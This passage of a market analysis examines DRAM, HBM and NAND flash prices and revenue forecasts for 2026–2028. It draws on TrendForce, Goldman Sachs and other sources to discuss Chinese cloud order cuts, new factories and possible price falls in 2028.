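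The blended price rises partly because customers are moving from HBM3E to the more expensive HBM4, which raises the average even if neither product's price changes. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that the blended price would rise 15–20% in the fourth quarter of 2026. The move to HBM4 probably explains most of that rise, since TrendForce had expected the price of HBM4 itself to stay flat.

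Samsung and SK hynix told investors in October that they had already agreed with their main customers on HBM prices and volumes for 2027. HBM prices for 2027 are therefore more certain than conventional DRAM prices, which makers and buyers still have to negotiate four times.

HBM also makes the average price of all DRAM rise faster than the conventional index. If HBM made up a tenth of all bits and cost the same per bit as other DRAM in 2026, a 121% rise in its price and a 44% rise in the average conventional price would raise the 2027 average for all DRAM by about 52%. DRAM as a whole could become much more expensive in 2027 even if news reports correctly describe conventional prices as flat that year.

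### DRAM spot prices in November 2026

DRAM spot prices fell in the second half of November, only slightly at first. On 17 November the average price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip did not change, while DDR4 chips lost 0.16% or 0.24% depending on their size, according to Eastmoney's *机构：DDR5 16Gb (2Gx8) 4800/5600现货均价较上日持平* (2026). Ten days later, 권 reported larger falls, including 0.71% for DDR5. If DDR5 fell that much every trading day, it would be about 14% cheaper after a month, but single days are not enough to establish such a pace.

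*D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* (서, 2026) reported on 18 November that sellers were cutting prices to clear stock while buyers waited for further falls. When enough buyers hold off because they expect lower prices, their waiting helps push prices down. Many buyers of consumer DRAM were also using up their inventories before ordering more.

Contract prices were still rising while spot prices fell, a contrast Edaily's analyst pointed out on 20 November. Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) reported on 1 December that the price of ordinary PC DRAM had risen for the eighth month in a row, though more slowly because PC demand was weak. This was presumably a contract price, since it was rising.

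Spot and contract prices can move in opposite directions because they mostly reflect different customers. Companies that buy on the spot market sell mostly to consumers, while cloud companies buy under contract and want more memory. Supply also differs, because the largest makers are shifting production to servers and the Taiwanese companies Nanya and Winbond are filling some of the gap in consumer DRAM.

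Contract prices can also keep rising simply because they have further to go. When spot prices shoot up, contract prices follow with a delay, and a falling spot price may still be well above the contract price. Two rough estimates suggest that this was the case in November:

- Conventional DRAM cost about as much as HBM in June. If that was $1.67 per gigabit, TrendForce's forecasts for the next two quarters bring it to about $2.20 by the end of the year.
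- DRAM makers earned nearly $200 billion in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint. If they shipped 10 exabytes, a quarter of the 40-exabyte estimate of capacity for 2026, the average price was $2.50 per gigabit. Another 12.5% brings it to about $2.80.

DDR5 cost $3.77 per gigabit on the spot market. By these estimates, the spot price could fall by a quarter or more before dropping below the contract price. If it fell further, PC makers would have a reason to buy more on the spot market and to press for lower contract prices.

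Weak spot trading is therefore an uncertain warning. Read's June *Memory Spot Price Update* described spot buyers as already unwilling to accept higher quotes, yet TrendForce went on to forecast contract price rises of more than 10% for each of the next two quarters. The November weakness is better evidence about consumer demand than about cloud companies' orders, and the plateau forecast depends more on those orders.

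### From contract prices to the price of a PC or phone

A change in contract prices takes months to reach shoppers. A PC maker agrees on a price for the quarter, stores the chips, builds them into notebooks and ships the notebooks to retailers, which may take weeks or months to sell them. In July TrendForce expected the prices of all notebooks to rise as more expensive parts gradually moved through these inventories.

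In an invented example, a notebook contains $200 of DRAM at fourth-quarter 2026 contract prices and $800 of other parts. The manufacturer sells the notebook two quarters after buying the chips. The example assumes that contract prices follow the midpoints of TrendForce's forecast ranges and level off in the second half of 2027.

| Notebook sold in | DRAM bought in | Cost of the DRAM | Cost of all parts |
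|---|---|---|---|
| 4Q26 | 2Q26 | $154 | $954 |
| 1Q27 | 3Q26 | $178 | $978 |
| 2Q27 | 4Q26 | $200 | $1,000 |
| 3Q27 | 1Q27 | $215 | $1,015 |
| 4Q27 | 2Q27 | $227 | $1,027 |
| 1Q28 | 3Q27 | $227 | $1,027 |

Between the fourth quarters of 2026 and 2027, the cost of the DRAM in each notebook sold rises by 47%, while the contract price rises by 13%. The total cost of parts rises by about 8%. Costs keep rising for two quarters after contract prices stop.

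Notebook prices may not follow this pattern exactly. A company that expects to pay more for its next batch of chips may raise prices before they arrive. It may also accept a lower profit, or keep the price the same and put less memory in each device. Phone makers were planning to raise retail prices in the third quarter of 2026, although TrendForce expected this to hurt sales.

PC makers are also stocking up ahead of an expected shortage in 2027, which will delay the effect of later price rises but leave them with expensive inventory if prices fall. They had little bargaining power in the meantime. 24/7 Wall St.'s *PC DRAM prices jump 13%-18% in Q4 as notebook demand collapses* (2026) reported a TrendForce forecast that PC DRAM prices would rise 13–18% in the fourth quarter of 2026, faster than those of conventional DRAM as a whole, while notebook shipments fell 9%.

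Memory kits for people who build or upgrade their own PCs contain little besides DRAM, so their prices depend much more directly on the price of chips. At $675, the 32-gigabyte kit that Pritchard described costs about $2.64 per gigabit, within the range of the two contract price estimates. This fits the explanation that sellers were still using chips bought earlier or under contract. As they replace that stock with more expensive chips, kit prices could keep rising even while spot prices fall.

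## Chinese order cuts and slower revenue growth in 2027

Whether DRAM prices level off in 2027 depends largely on how much cloud companies order, and in the last quarter of 2026 some of them began to order less. On 25 November TrendForce lowered its forecasts of memory makers' 2027 revenue, citing order cuts by Chinese cloud companies. It now expects $1.153 trillion from DRAM, 69% more than in 2026, and $419.3 billion from NAND flash, 29% more. The cuts help explain the lower forecasts. The title of TrendForce's press release also links them to slower revenue growth, but growth would have slowed sharply even without them.

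### Which orders Chinese cloud companies cut

Early in the fourth quarter of 2026, some Chinese cloud service providers (CSPs) reduced the amount of server DRAM they planned to buy in 2027, according to TechPowerUp's *Cuts to Chinese CSP Demand Expecting to Slowing Memory Industry Revenue Growth*, a reprint of the press release. They cut only purchases outside their long-term agreements. Around the middle of the quarter, Chinese CSPs also scaled back their plans to buy enterprise SSDs. The press release does not name the companies or give the size of either cut.

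The press release gives only one reason for the order cuts, concern about a shortage of GPUs (the processors that do most AI work), and that reason applies only to the SSDs. Coverage of a TrendForce report on NAND flash from about a week earlier gives other reasons. Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026) cites high inventories and fierce competition on token prices, what companies charge for the text their AI models read and write. TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026) adds that Chinese companies have been slower than expected to make money from AI.

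How long orders stay low depends on which reason matters most. A company that cannot get GPUs has no use for the memory for the same servers, so a GPU shortage reduces memory orders for as long as it lasts. That depends partly on China's own restrictions on buying GPUs from abroad, according to Evertiq. High inventories have a more temporary effect, because a company with three months of spare SSDs can skip three months of orders but then has to buy again. Poor income from AI could reduce orders for longest, because a company that doesn't expect to earn back the cost of its servers has reason to build fewer of them.

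Price may be another reason for the DRAM cuts. Nikkei had reported that some Chinese companies were postponing DRAM purchases because of the cost. That would fit with the companies cutting only purchases made outside long-term agreements, since some of those agreements cap the price.

Some of the canceled orders may never have reflected real needs. During a shortage, buyers often order extra in the hope of receiving enough, then cancel the excess when they become less worried. The 2027 forecast also relies on purchasing plans that had changed only days or weeks earlier. The change came in the middle of the fourth quarter, which is mid-November, and Evertiq and TechSpot were already covering TrendForce's NAND flash report on 19 November.

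### Why North American buyers took up the DRAM

North American cloud companies had wanted more DRAM than they could get, so they quickly bought the server DRAM that Chinese companies gave up. In July TrendForce estimated that DRAM supply would fall 1–2% short of demand in 2026, and expected the gap to widen in 2027. In such a market, makers that lose one buyer can sell the same chips to another.

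In NAND flash, supply and demand were closer to balance, so a cut in orders could leave chips unsold. The invented numbers below show how similar cuts can have different results.

| | DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | 100 | 100 |
| Orders before the cuts | 103 | 101 |
| Chinese cuts | −2 | −4 |
| New North American orders | 0 | +2 |
| Orders after the cuts | 101 | 99 |
| Result | Makers sell everything | Makers have 1 unit left over |

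In this example, North American buyers take up the DRAM without ordering more, because makers could not fill all their earlier orders. They order more NAND flash, but not enough to make up for the cuts.

A small cut in orders could end the DRAM shortage. If the shortfall is only 1–2% of demand, a net cut of more than 2% would be enough. TrendForce expected a larger shortfall in 2027, but it made that estimate before the cuts and relied on strong server demand. The DRAM market now depends more heavily on a few North American companies, and if they also cut their orders, there may be no other buyers for the supply.

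The cuts can also slow price rises even if makers sell every chip. A maker has less bargaining power with a North American cloud company when no Chinese company is offering to buy the same modules. This may be how the cuts lowered TrendForce's DRAM revenue forecast. In its press release, TrendForce attributes the lower forecast to price increases that shrink each quarter, and still describes strong growth in demand for bits.

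But the cuts are only one possible cause of the smaller price increases. Price ceilings in long-term agreements and buyers' limited budgets would slow DRAM price increases even without the cuts. The link between the Chinese cuts and the lower revenue forecast is therefore weaker for DRAM than for NAND flash.

### Why NAND flash moved into surplus

Enterprise SSDs take 48% of global NAND flash supply, according to Counterpoint figures in TechSpot's *Enterprise SSDs now consume 48% of global NAND flash supply* (2026). A net fall of 10% in enterprise SSD orders would remove nearly 5% of total NAND demand.

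Long-term agreements concentrate a fall in demand on the supply they don't cover. Most NAND flash makers have committed about half of their 2027 capacity. If total demand fell by 3% and every customer with an agreement still took its full volume, demand for the uncommitted half would fall by 6%. Makers would compete harder for those sales, and prices there would probably fall first.

TrendForce expects makers to produce 25–30% more bits of NAND flash in 2027 than in 2026. Evertiq reports that TrendForce expects their capital spending to rise 26.7% to $29.9 billion in 2027, which implies about $23.6 billion in 2026. The 2027 spending would be only about 7% of the revenue TrendForce forecasts for that year.

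Makers can add so many bits at this cost because much of the growth comes from existing factories. In July TrendForce said that makers had to rely mainly on better production processes because they lacked factory space and were giving priority to DRAM. They are stacking more layers of memory cells and making more QLC flash, which stores four bits per cell, a third more than three-bit flash.

These improvements reduce the cost of each bit, which may explain why most makers are going ahead with them despite the weaker outlook. A maker that stopped upgrading would have higher costs than its competitors when prices fell. YMTC is an exception and has slightly trimmed its expansion plans, according to TechSpot. 권 reported that it has also become more flexible in price negotiations, so its smaller expansion may do little to support prices.

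Phone and PC makers are unlikely to absorb the extra supply. They have used up the memory they bought cheaply, and TrendForce expects them to respond to higher costs by putting less storage in each device. The DRAM shortage is part of the cause, because phones need both DRAM and NAND flash. When DRAM makes phones more expensive, people buy fewer of them, and phone makers need less NAND flash.

Enterprise SSD demand would have to grow by roughly 57% in 2027 to prevent a surplus if other demand stayed flat, and by roughly 68% if other demand fell 10%. These figures assume that supply and demand balanced at 100 units in 2026, with 48 going into enterprise SSDs and 52 into everything else. With supply at 127.5 units in 2027, the middle of TrendForce's range, enterprise SSDs would have to take 75.5 units if other buyers still took 52.

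NAND flash was therefore vulnerable to a surplus even before Chinese companies cut their orders. In July, TrendForce had already forecast that growing output and weak consumer demand would ease the shortage in the second half of 2027. The cuts seem to have brought the turning point forward rather than caused it on their own.

### What this means for NAND flash prices

TrendForce lowered its forecast for NAND flash contract prices in the fourth quarter of 2026 from a 15–20% rise to an 8–13% rise, according to *存储芯片将出现分化？* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社). It expects prices to be flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027. From the second quarter, it expects prices to fall for every type of NAND flash product, and the declines could grow during the year.

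TechSpot puts the start of the decline in the second quarter and notes that TrendForce had previously expected it in the third. Other reports put it in the first. The reports probably differ because TrendForce's first-quarter forecast includes the possibility that prices stay flat, so the second quarter is the first in which it definitely expects them to fall. Either way, TrendForce now expects the decline to start one or two quarters earlier than before.

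The weaker fourth quarter also lowers every later price. If NAND flash cost 100 in the third quarter of 2026, it would have reached 117.5 in the fourth at the midpoint of the old forecast, but reaches only 110.5 under the new one. Prices would therefore be 6% lower throughout 2027 than under the old forecast, even if TrendForce had not changed the price movements it expected in later quarters. After a 2.5% fall in the first quarter of 2027, NAND flash would cost about 108, still more than in the third quarter of 2026.

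Spot prices have already dropped sharply. TechSpot cited Bank of America figures showing that the price of 512-gigabit wafers had fallen by as much as 32% from the previous quarter, to $14.30, and the price of 1-terabit products by 19%, to $24.90. TrendForce put the recent fall in spot prices at more than 20%, as distributors tried to clear their stock.

The order cuts probably explain only part of this fall, because cloud companies buy mostly under contract. Han (2026) reported on 5 November in *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* that suppliers already thought NAND flash prices could not rise further after about 18 months of gains. They still saw demand, but consumers had lost interest at such high prices. Kioxia had also become more cautious about the next quarter.

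Some Chinese sellers also needed cash to settle accounts and repay loans before the end of the year, according to DIGITIMES's *中國市場年底結算壓力 消費性NAND參差不齊加大價格亂流* (2026). Lower-grade chips and dumping by some sellers pushed prices down further. The need for cash should ease after the new year, so contract prices will probably fall less than spot prices have.

Samsung and SK hynix earned 47% of the world's NAND flash revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures reported by 권. 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects the downturn to put more pressure on both companies. But both also sell DRAM, and TrendForce expects DRAM revenue to grow far more than NAND flash revenue. Kioxia and SanDisk specialize in NAND flash, so they don't have DRAM sales to offset the downturn.

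### The revenue forecasts

TrendForce's new forecasts and growth rates imply 2026 revenue of about $682 billion for DRAM ($1,153 billion divided by 1.69) and about $325 billion for NAND flash ($419.3 billion divided by 1.29). The same calculation gives 2025 revenue from the 2026 forecasts and growth rates in TrendForce's May press release, *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026).

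| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | $154 billion | $682 billion | $1,153 billion | 344% | 69% |
| NAND flash | $71 billion | $325 billion | $419 billion | 357% | 29% |
| Total | $225 billion | $1,007 billion | $1,572 billion | 348% | 56% |

Memory makers' revenue growth slows steeply to 56% in 2027, but the slowdown is less dramatic in dollars. Revenue rises by about $783 billion in 2026 and by another $565 billion in 2027. DRAM accounts for 83% of the 2027 increase.

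The $682 billion implied for 2026 can be checked against third-quarter results. DRAM makers earned nearly $200 billion that quarter, according to Counterpoint, and 심 reported that DRAM revenue was 24.5% higher than in the second quarter, which puts second-quarter revenue at about $161 billion. If bit shipments were about the same in the first quarter as in the second, and about the same in the fourth as in the third, TrendForce's price forecasts suggest revenue of about $100 billion in the first quarter and $225 billion in the fourth. The four quarters add up to $686 billion, within 1% of the implied total. The match is partly luck, because the calculation combines figures from different sources and applies conventional DRAM prices to all DRAM, but $682 billion is clearly plausible.

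Gartner's August forecast was much lower, at $837 billion for all memory in 2026. Gartner expected DRAM revenue to grow by 246.6% and NAND flash revenue by 371.9%. Together with its total for 2025, these rates imply only about $557 billion for DRAM in 2026. DRAM revenue was about $361 billion in the second and third quarters alone, which would leave $196 billion for the first and fourth combined. That is less than third-quarter revenue, and DRAM prices were still rising in the fourth. Gartner's forecast for 2026 therefore looks far too low, and its forecast of $1,075.5 billion for 2027 probably does too.

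### How much of DRAM's growth comes from price

Revenue is the number of bits sold times the average price per bit, so their growth factors multiply. TrendForce's quarterly price forecasts imply that conventional DRAM will cost about 44% more on average in 2027 than in 2026. If all DRAM prices rose that much, makers would still need about 17% more revenue (1.69 / 1.44 ≈ 1.17) from selling more bits and more of the expensive kinds to reach 69% revenue growth.

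This 17% is sensitive to the price forecast. If prices follow the low end of TrendForce's range in every quarter of 2027, the average price rises by a little over a third, and the remaining growth has to be nearly a quarter. If they follow the high end, the average price rises by more than half, and the remaining growth has to be only about a tenth.

HBM accounts for part of the remainder, because its price is set to rise much faster than that of other DRAM. If HBM made up a tenth of all bits and started at the same price as other DRAM, the average DRAM price would rise by about 52%, and makers would need to sell only about 11% more bits to reach 69% revenue growth. HBM's higher price alone would add about $83 billion to revenue, more than a sixth of DRAM's total increase. This part of the forecast is relatively secure because Samsung and SK hynix have already settled their main HBM contracts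 for 2027.

TrendForce's August supply estimates help show which bit growth is more likely. If total DRAM shipments in 2026 are set at 100 bits, the estimates imply that servers receive 51 bits that year and about 65 in 2027.

| Growth in total DRAM bits | Total in 2027 (2026 = 100) | Left for phones, PCs and other devices | Change from 49 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 111 | 46 | −6% |
| 17% | 117 | 52 | +7% |

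Growth of 11% fits better with the rest of TrendForce's outlook. TrendForce expects phone and notebook shipments to fall in 2027, and it would be odd for those devices to receive more DRAM during a shortage. With 11% growth, servers would take about 58% of DRAM bits, close to the share of over 60% that Nikkei reported. This conclusion is rough because the forecasts were made months apart. On either assumption, though, higher prices account for most of DRAM's revenue growth.

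Each 1% change in the average price of all DRAM in 2027 changes revenue by about $11.5 billion, so even small errors in the price forecast matter. If conventional DRAM prices go flat in the second half instead of continuing to rise along the middle of TrendForce's range, the year's average would be only about 2% lower. If all DRAM followed the same path, revenue would be about $23 billion lower. A plateau late in 2027 would reduce revenue more in 2028, when the lower price would apply all year.

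### How NAND flash revenue can grow while prices fall

NAND flash revenue could grow by 29% even though TrendForce expects contract prices to fall for most of 2027. If makers sell all of the 25–30% increase in bit supply, the average price for the year has to be between 1% lower and 3% higher than in 2026. Prices start 2027 well above the 2026 average, so they can fall for several quarters before the 2027 average drops below it.

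Judging by the five largest makers' revenue, the industry may stop growing after the end of 2026. They earned $86.2 billion from NAND flash in the third quarter, according to TrendForce. YMTC ranked below SanDisk, so it earned less than $11 billion. Excluding producers smaller than YMTC, total revenue was between about $86 billion and $97 billion. If it rose by 10.5% in the fourth quarter, in line with TrendForce's new price forecast, and stayed at that level throughout 2027, annual revenue would be between about $381 billion and $430 billion.

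TrendForce's forecast of $419.3 billion is within that range. Makers' quarterly revenue could stay at its end-of-2026 level throughout 2027 and still produce annual growth of close to 29%. The additional bits shipped would roughly offset the falling prices. Investors may take the annual figure as a sign of a growing market, even though the quarterly figures show little or no growth.

### What TrendForce lowered its forecasts from

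The press release does not include the forecasts that TrendForce lowered, so the size of the reduction is unclear. Those forecasts can't be the ones from May, which were lower than November's.

| Forecast | Total revenue in 2026 | Total revenue in 2027 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, January 2026 | $552 billion | $843 billion | 53% |
| TrendForce, May 2026 | $889 billion | $1,283 billion | 44% |
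| Gartner, August 2026 | $837 billion | $1,076 billion | 28% |
| TrendForce, November 2026 | $1,007 billion | $1,572 billion | 56% |

The January figures come from TrendForce's *AI Architecture Evolution Set to Drive Memory Market Revenue* (2026). In May TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 by about half, to $903.3 billion for DRAM and $379.4 billion for NAND flash. November's lowered forecasts are still higher than May's, by 28% for DRAM and 11% for NAND flash. TrendForce must therefore have raised both forecasts at least once between May and November before reversing part of the increase.

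Prices and cloud spending both help explain the increase. In May, TrendForce expected capital spending by the nine largest cloud companies to grow by 79% in 2026. By August, it expected growth of 98% for major cloud companies, though the group may not have been exactly the same. Higher budgets let these companies pay more for memory, and rising memory prices were one reason they needed higher budgets.

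We can roughly estimate the size of that revision from the forecast changes in NAND flash prices. Suppose TrendForce had earlier expected prices to rise 17.5% in the fourth quarter of 2026, stay flat in the first half of 2027 and then fall 5% in each of the last two quarters. Suppose it now expects prices to rise 10.5% in the fourth quarter of 2026, then fall 2.5% in the first quarter of 2027 and 5% in each of the other three. The average price in 2027 would then be about 12% lower than on the earlier path. If the number of bits were the same, the earlier revenue forecast would have been about $475 billion, or about $56 billion more than the current one.

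The 5% declines are assumptions, and steeper falls on the new path would make the revision larger. TrendForce may also have reduced its estimate of how many bits makers will sell. For DRAM, too little is known about the earlier price path to make even a rough guess. A flat second half could account for $23 billion of the revision, but TrendForce might previously have expected much faster price rises throughout the year.

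### Why growth slows so much

Even a large revision would explain only a small part of the slowdown. If TrendForce had lowered its two forecasts by $200 billion in total, entirely because of the Chinese cuts, revenue without the cuts would have grown by about 76% in 2027 instead of 56%. That is still far below the growth of about 348% in 2026. To match that rate, memory makers' revenue would have to reach about $4.5 trillion in 2027.

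TrendForce also expected much slower revenue growth in 2027 before Chinese companies cut orders. In January it forecast 53%, and in May 44%. Its November forecast of 56% is higher than both, although revenue now grows from a much higher 2026 level.

DRAM revenue growth slows in 2027 mainly because prices cannot keep rising so quickly. Price accounted for nearly all of the growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026, when shipments rose by only about 4%. In 2027, shipments should grow faster, by perhaps 11–17%, but the average price should rise by around half instead of more than quadrupling.

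Like TrendForce, Counterpoint expects price rises to fade, with even smaller DRAM price increases through the first quarter of 2027 and stable prices around the middle of the year, according to EconoTimes.

The cuts matter much more for NAND flash. In May TrendForce expected NAND flash revenue to grow by 40% in 2027, almost as fast as DRAM revenue. It now expects 29%, less than half of DRAM's rate. This is partly because the starting point is higher, as its implied revenue for 2026 has risen by 20% since May. But its revenue forecast for 2027 has risen by only 11%, which fits with a market that was stronger in 2026 and then turned earlier than expected.

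## Will DRAM prices fall in 2028?

TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices to start falling in the first quarter of 2028, or one quarter earlier if demand weakens further. It bases this on memory makers adding bits faster than data centers add servers. Samsung and SK hynix expect memory to stay scarce through 2028, but prices can start to fall before a shortage ends.

### TrendForce's two scenarios

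TrendForce published two scenarios for conventional DRAM on 27 November because it could not yet tell how strongly recent events would affect demand, according to 第一财经. Companies across the supply chain had been reviewing their production and sales plans for 2027 and 2028 since early in the fourth quarter, and DRAM purchasing had slowed slightly. すまほん!! gives a fuller account of the scenarios.

| | Base scenario | Pessimistic scenario |
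|---|---|---|
| Growth in server shipments | Slows in 2028 | Slows as early as 2027 |
| Buyers' behavior | Purchasing loses a little momentum | Server makers cut orders further, and companies throughout the supply chain run down their stocks |
| Contract prices in 2H27 | May go flat | Start to fall in 4Q27 |
| Contract prices in 2028 | Fall for all DRAM products from 1Q28 | Fall more steeply |

Press accounts of TrendForce's two scenarios give no percentages for 2028 and no probabilities. TrendForce also offered no optimistic scenario, so the two don't cover the full range of possible outcomes. Prices can exceed even a scenario modeled as the absolute ceiling, as average DRAM prices did in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026).

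### How far prices could fall

Goldman Sachs expects Samsung's and SK hynix's conventional DRAM prices to rise by 31–32% in 2027 and fall by 19–20% in 2028, as 陳 (2026) reported in *高盛：記憶體明年最缺 2028恐跌2成*. Goldman had previously expected SK hynix's prices to fall by 5%. GF Securities in Hong Kong expects a 50% fall, from $16 per gigabyte in 2027 to $8 in 2028, according to 金融界's *广发证券（香港）下调2027年DRAM合约价格涨幅预期* (2026). GF's optimistic scenario has prices at $12 and its pessimistic one at $4.

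The table compares these forecasts, treated as yearly averages, with earlier prices. The 2026 average comes from TrendForce's quarterly forecasts. The last column also uses Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter of 2026, which include HBM, so the multiples are rough.

| Forecast | 2028 price compared with 2027 | Compared with the 2026 average | Multiple of the 3Q25 price |
|---|---|---|---|
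| Goldman Sachs | 19–20% lower | About 6% higher | 4.2 |
| GF Securities, optimistic | 25% lower | About 4% higher | 4.1 |
| GF Securities, base | 50% lower | About 31% lower | 2.7 |
| GF Securities, pessimistic | 75% lower | About 65% lower | 1.4 |

If Goldman is right, DRAM will cost slightly more in 2028 than it did on average in 2026. Even in GF's pessimistic scenario, it would cost more than in the third quarter of 2025.

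Prices can fall much further during a year than their yearly average does. If prices ended 2027 at that year's average, they would have to drop by 8–9% in every quarter of 2028 to produce Goldman's figure, and would finish the year about 30% down. On the same assumption, GF's base scenario would require drops of 26% a quarter, and prices would finish about 70% down. If GF's $16 and $8 are year-end prices rather than yearly averages, drops of 16% a quarter would be enough.

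Goldman's forecast is a more independent check on TrendForce's than GF's is. GF's analyst, 蒲得宇, lowered the four quarterly price rises forecast for 2027 from 10%, 7%, 5% and 3% to 6%, 3%, 0% and 0% in response to TrendForce's finding that demand was weaker than expected, so GF's agreement with TrendForce adds little independent evidence. Goldman built its forecast from its own estimates of supply and demand, and published it on 23 November, before TrendForce lowered its revenue forecasts or released its scenarios.

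| Goldman's DRAM estimates | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in total demand | 33% | 24% | 17% |
| Growth in server demand, without HBM | 63% | 32% | 21% |
| Growth in total supply | not given | about 23% (implied) | 22% |
| Growth in CXMT's supply | 48% | 36% | 32% |
| Shortage | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.2% |

The other figures imply that supply will grow 23% in 2027. If demand is 100 in 2026 and supply is 95.9, demand in 2027 is 124 and supply, 5.1% short of that, is 117.7.

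### Will new supply arrive in time?

TrendForce expects DRAM bit supply to grow strongly from 2026 through 2028 as makers add capacity and shrink the circuits on each chip. Samsung and SK hynix have set dates for five new factories, according to 财联社's *又一家大厂警告！宇瞻科技CEO称明年全球DRAM供应量将下降70%* (2026).

| Factory | Maker | Expected start of production |
|---|---|---|
| Yongin Y1 | SK hynix | February 2027 (brought forward) |
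| Pyeongtaek P5, Fab 1 | Samsung | July 2027 |
| Yongin Y2 | SK hynix | Second half of 2028 (brought forward) |
| Pyeongtaek P5, Fab 2 | Samsung | 2029 (brought forward) |
| Yongin | Samsung | 2029 (brought forward) |

Only Y1 and Samsung's first P5 factory can add much to supply in 2028. Y2 opens too late to add much before 2029. P5 opens just two quarters before TrendForce expects prices to fall, so a delay of a few months could push much of its early output past that date.

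According to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) of 22 July, all three leading makers had new factories on the way, and Micron was moving to advanced processes most aggressively. An industry forecast cited by 财联社 in July has wafer supply growing by 12% a year and bit supply by 20% a year in 2027 and 2028, which implies about 7% more bits per wafer each year.

CXMT is growing faster than the industry. On Goldman's figures, it will produce about 2.7 times as many bits in 2028 as in 2025. In December 2025, TrendForce expected CXMT's capacity growth to slow until it finished new facilities (*DRAM Market Bulletin*, 2025). The bulletin of 28 January 2026 reported that the company was speeding up its move to advanced processes and concentrating on high-capacity DDR5 and HBM, which would bring it into closer competition with the three leaders. But CXMT is too small to end the shortage alone.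 If it made a tenth of the world's DRAM bits in 2026, its growth would add between three and four percentage points to world supply in each of the next two years. Most of the 22% supply growth that Goldman forecasts for 2028 has to come from other makers.

HBM could absorb much of the new supply. In the forecast that 财联社 cited, about half of the growth in bits goes to HBM, and supply of conventional DRAM grows by only 15% a year while demand for it grows by 22%. After two years, conventional DRAM supply would have fallen a further 11% behind demand, and a price fall in 2028 would be hard to explain. But the forecast dates from July or earlier, before buyers began to revise their plans, and it has demand growing equally fast in both years, whereas Goldman expects growth in total demand to slow to 17% in 2028.

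Forecast growth in output can also fail to reach customers. In March 2026 Counterpoint expected five makers to raise their DRAM output by 26% that year, according to PC Gamer's *There is no scenario where memory prices correct in the second half*. Yet Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter show shipments only about 4% higher than a year earlier. The year-earlier quarter may have been unusually strong because makers were selling from stock. But Han reported in October that manufacturers were still restricting shipments. If they are holding chips back, supply in 2028 depends on how much they choose to sell as well as how much they can make. A maker that expects prices to fall has a reason to sell those chips sooner.

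Makers could also choose to build more slowly. In December 2025, Samsung and SK hynix were signaling to investment banks that they were cautious about expanding, according to TrendForce News. By July 2026, both had moved up the opening dates of factories. Doing that is expensive, so it is better evidence of their plans than their earlier remarks to bankers.

### Will demand grow more slowly?

DRAM prices can fall without a drop in demand. In TrendForce's base scenario, the number of servers sold still grows in 2028, but more slowly.

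On Goldman's figures, it would take little to end the shortage. With 2027 demand set at 100, supply rises from 94.9 in 2027 to about 115.8 in 2028. If demand grew by 17%, the shortage would shrink to about 1%. Growth of 16% would nearly close the gap, and growth of 12% would leave makers with over 3% more than buyers wanted. If demand grew by 22%, as fast as supply, the shortage would stay at its 2027 level.

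TrendForce named several events that could slow demand, including the result of the US midterm elections in November 2026, which may affect how quickly companies build data centers. A delay would postpone most memory orders rather than cancel them, since a company has little use for servers before it has a building and power to run them. But postponing orders from early 2028 to 2029 would still lower prices in 2028, when the new factories will be increasing their output. On 21 November Elon Musk warned that late data centers could also leave the AI industry needing hundreds of billions of dollars in extra working capital, 권 reported.

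Another risk is that Nvidia may change how it supports the financing of neoclouds. These companies depend heavily on borrowed money, so less help from Nvidia could force some to invest less or merge. Kim Yong-kwan, who heads strategy for Samsung's chip division, played down this risk at a Morgan Stanley conference in Singapore on 18 November. He put neoclouds at about 8% of the market, "relatively small and limited" in Kwon's account. He thought financial trouble at some of them was unlikely to threaten AI's overall growth.

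But 8% is large compared with the shortage. If the figure is a share of DRAM demand, a 15% cut in neoclouds' planned purchases would eliminate the 1.2% shortage that Goldman expects in 2028. Kim's view is stronger if larger cloud companies take over a failing neocloud's customers. Those companies would need more servers, so most of the demand for memory would move to them unless the customers themselves wanted less computing.

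Export controls are the third risk. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has introduced a rule that limits advanced AI chips for data centers that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Chip foundries also need BIS's permission to export, re-export or transfer restricted advanced chips made for Chinese designers. TrendForce thinks these rules could hold back DRAM demand in Asia, and its pessimistic scenario includes stricter ones.

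The permit rule may reduce worldwide demand for memory more than the limit on data centers does. While Nvidia's processors are scarce, a processor that an Asian data center can't buy will probably go to a buyer elsewhere, who will need memory for the same kind of server. But when a foundry can't deliver a Chinese-designed processor, there is no second buyer, and the memory that would have gone with it stays unsold.

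Weak earnings from AI could slow spending everywhere. Kyung Kye-hyun, a former president of Samsung's chip division, argued in May that AI companies will buy less hardware if they keep spending more than they earn, according to TweakTown's *Former Samsung boss says when the memory crisis will be over*. Such a slowdown could hurt the market more than trouble at neoclouds, because the large North American companies that took up the canceled Chinese orders would also cut back.

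So far, though, forecasts of server demand have been rising. In its November report, Goldman raised its estimates of server DRAM demand by 17% for 2027 and 18% for 2028, while lowering them for PCs by about 8–10% and for phones by about 3–7%. 陳 reported that some investors on social media took the server figures as a sign that the boom would continue, but Goldman predicted lower prices in the same report.

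Goldman's revisions suggest that a fall in prices would depend more on growing supply than on weak demand. If both versions of its forecast start from the same demand in 2025, its old and new growth rates imply that it raised its estimate of total DRAM demand in 2028 by about 6%. But the shortage it expects that year shrank from 3.9% to 1.2%, so it must have raised its estimate of supply by about 9%. Goldman now expects more demand in 2028 than it did before, but also a larger fall in prices. If it is right, prices could fall without any of the political or financial events that TrendForce listed.

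### Can buyers order less despite long-term agreements?

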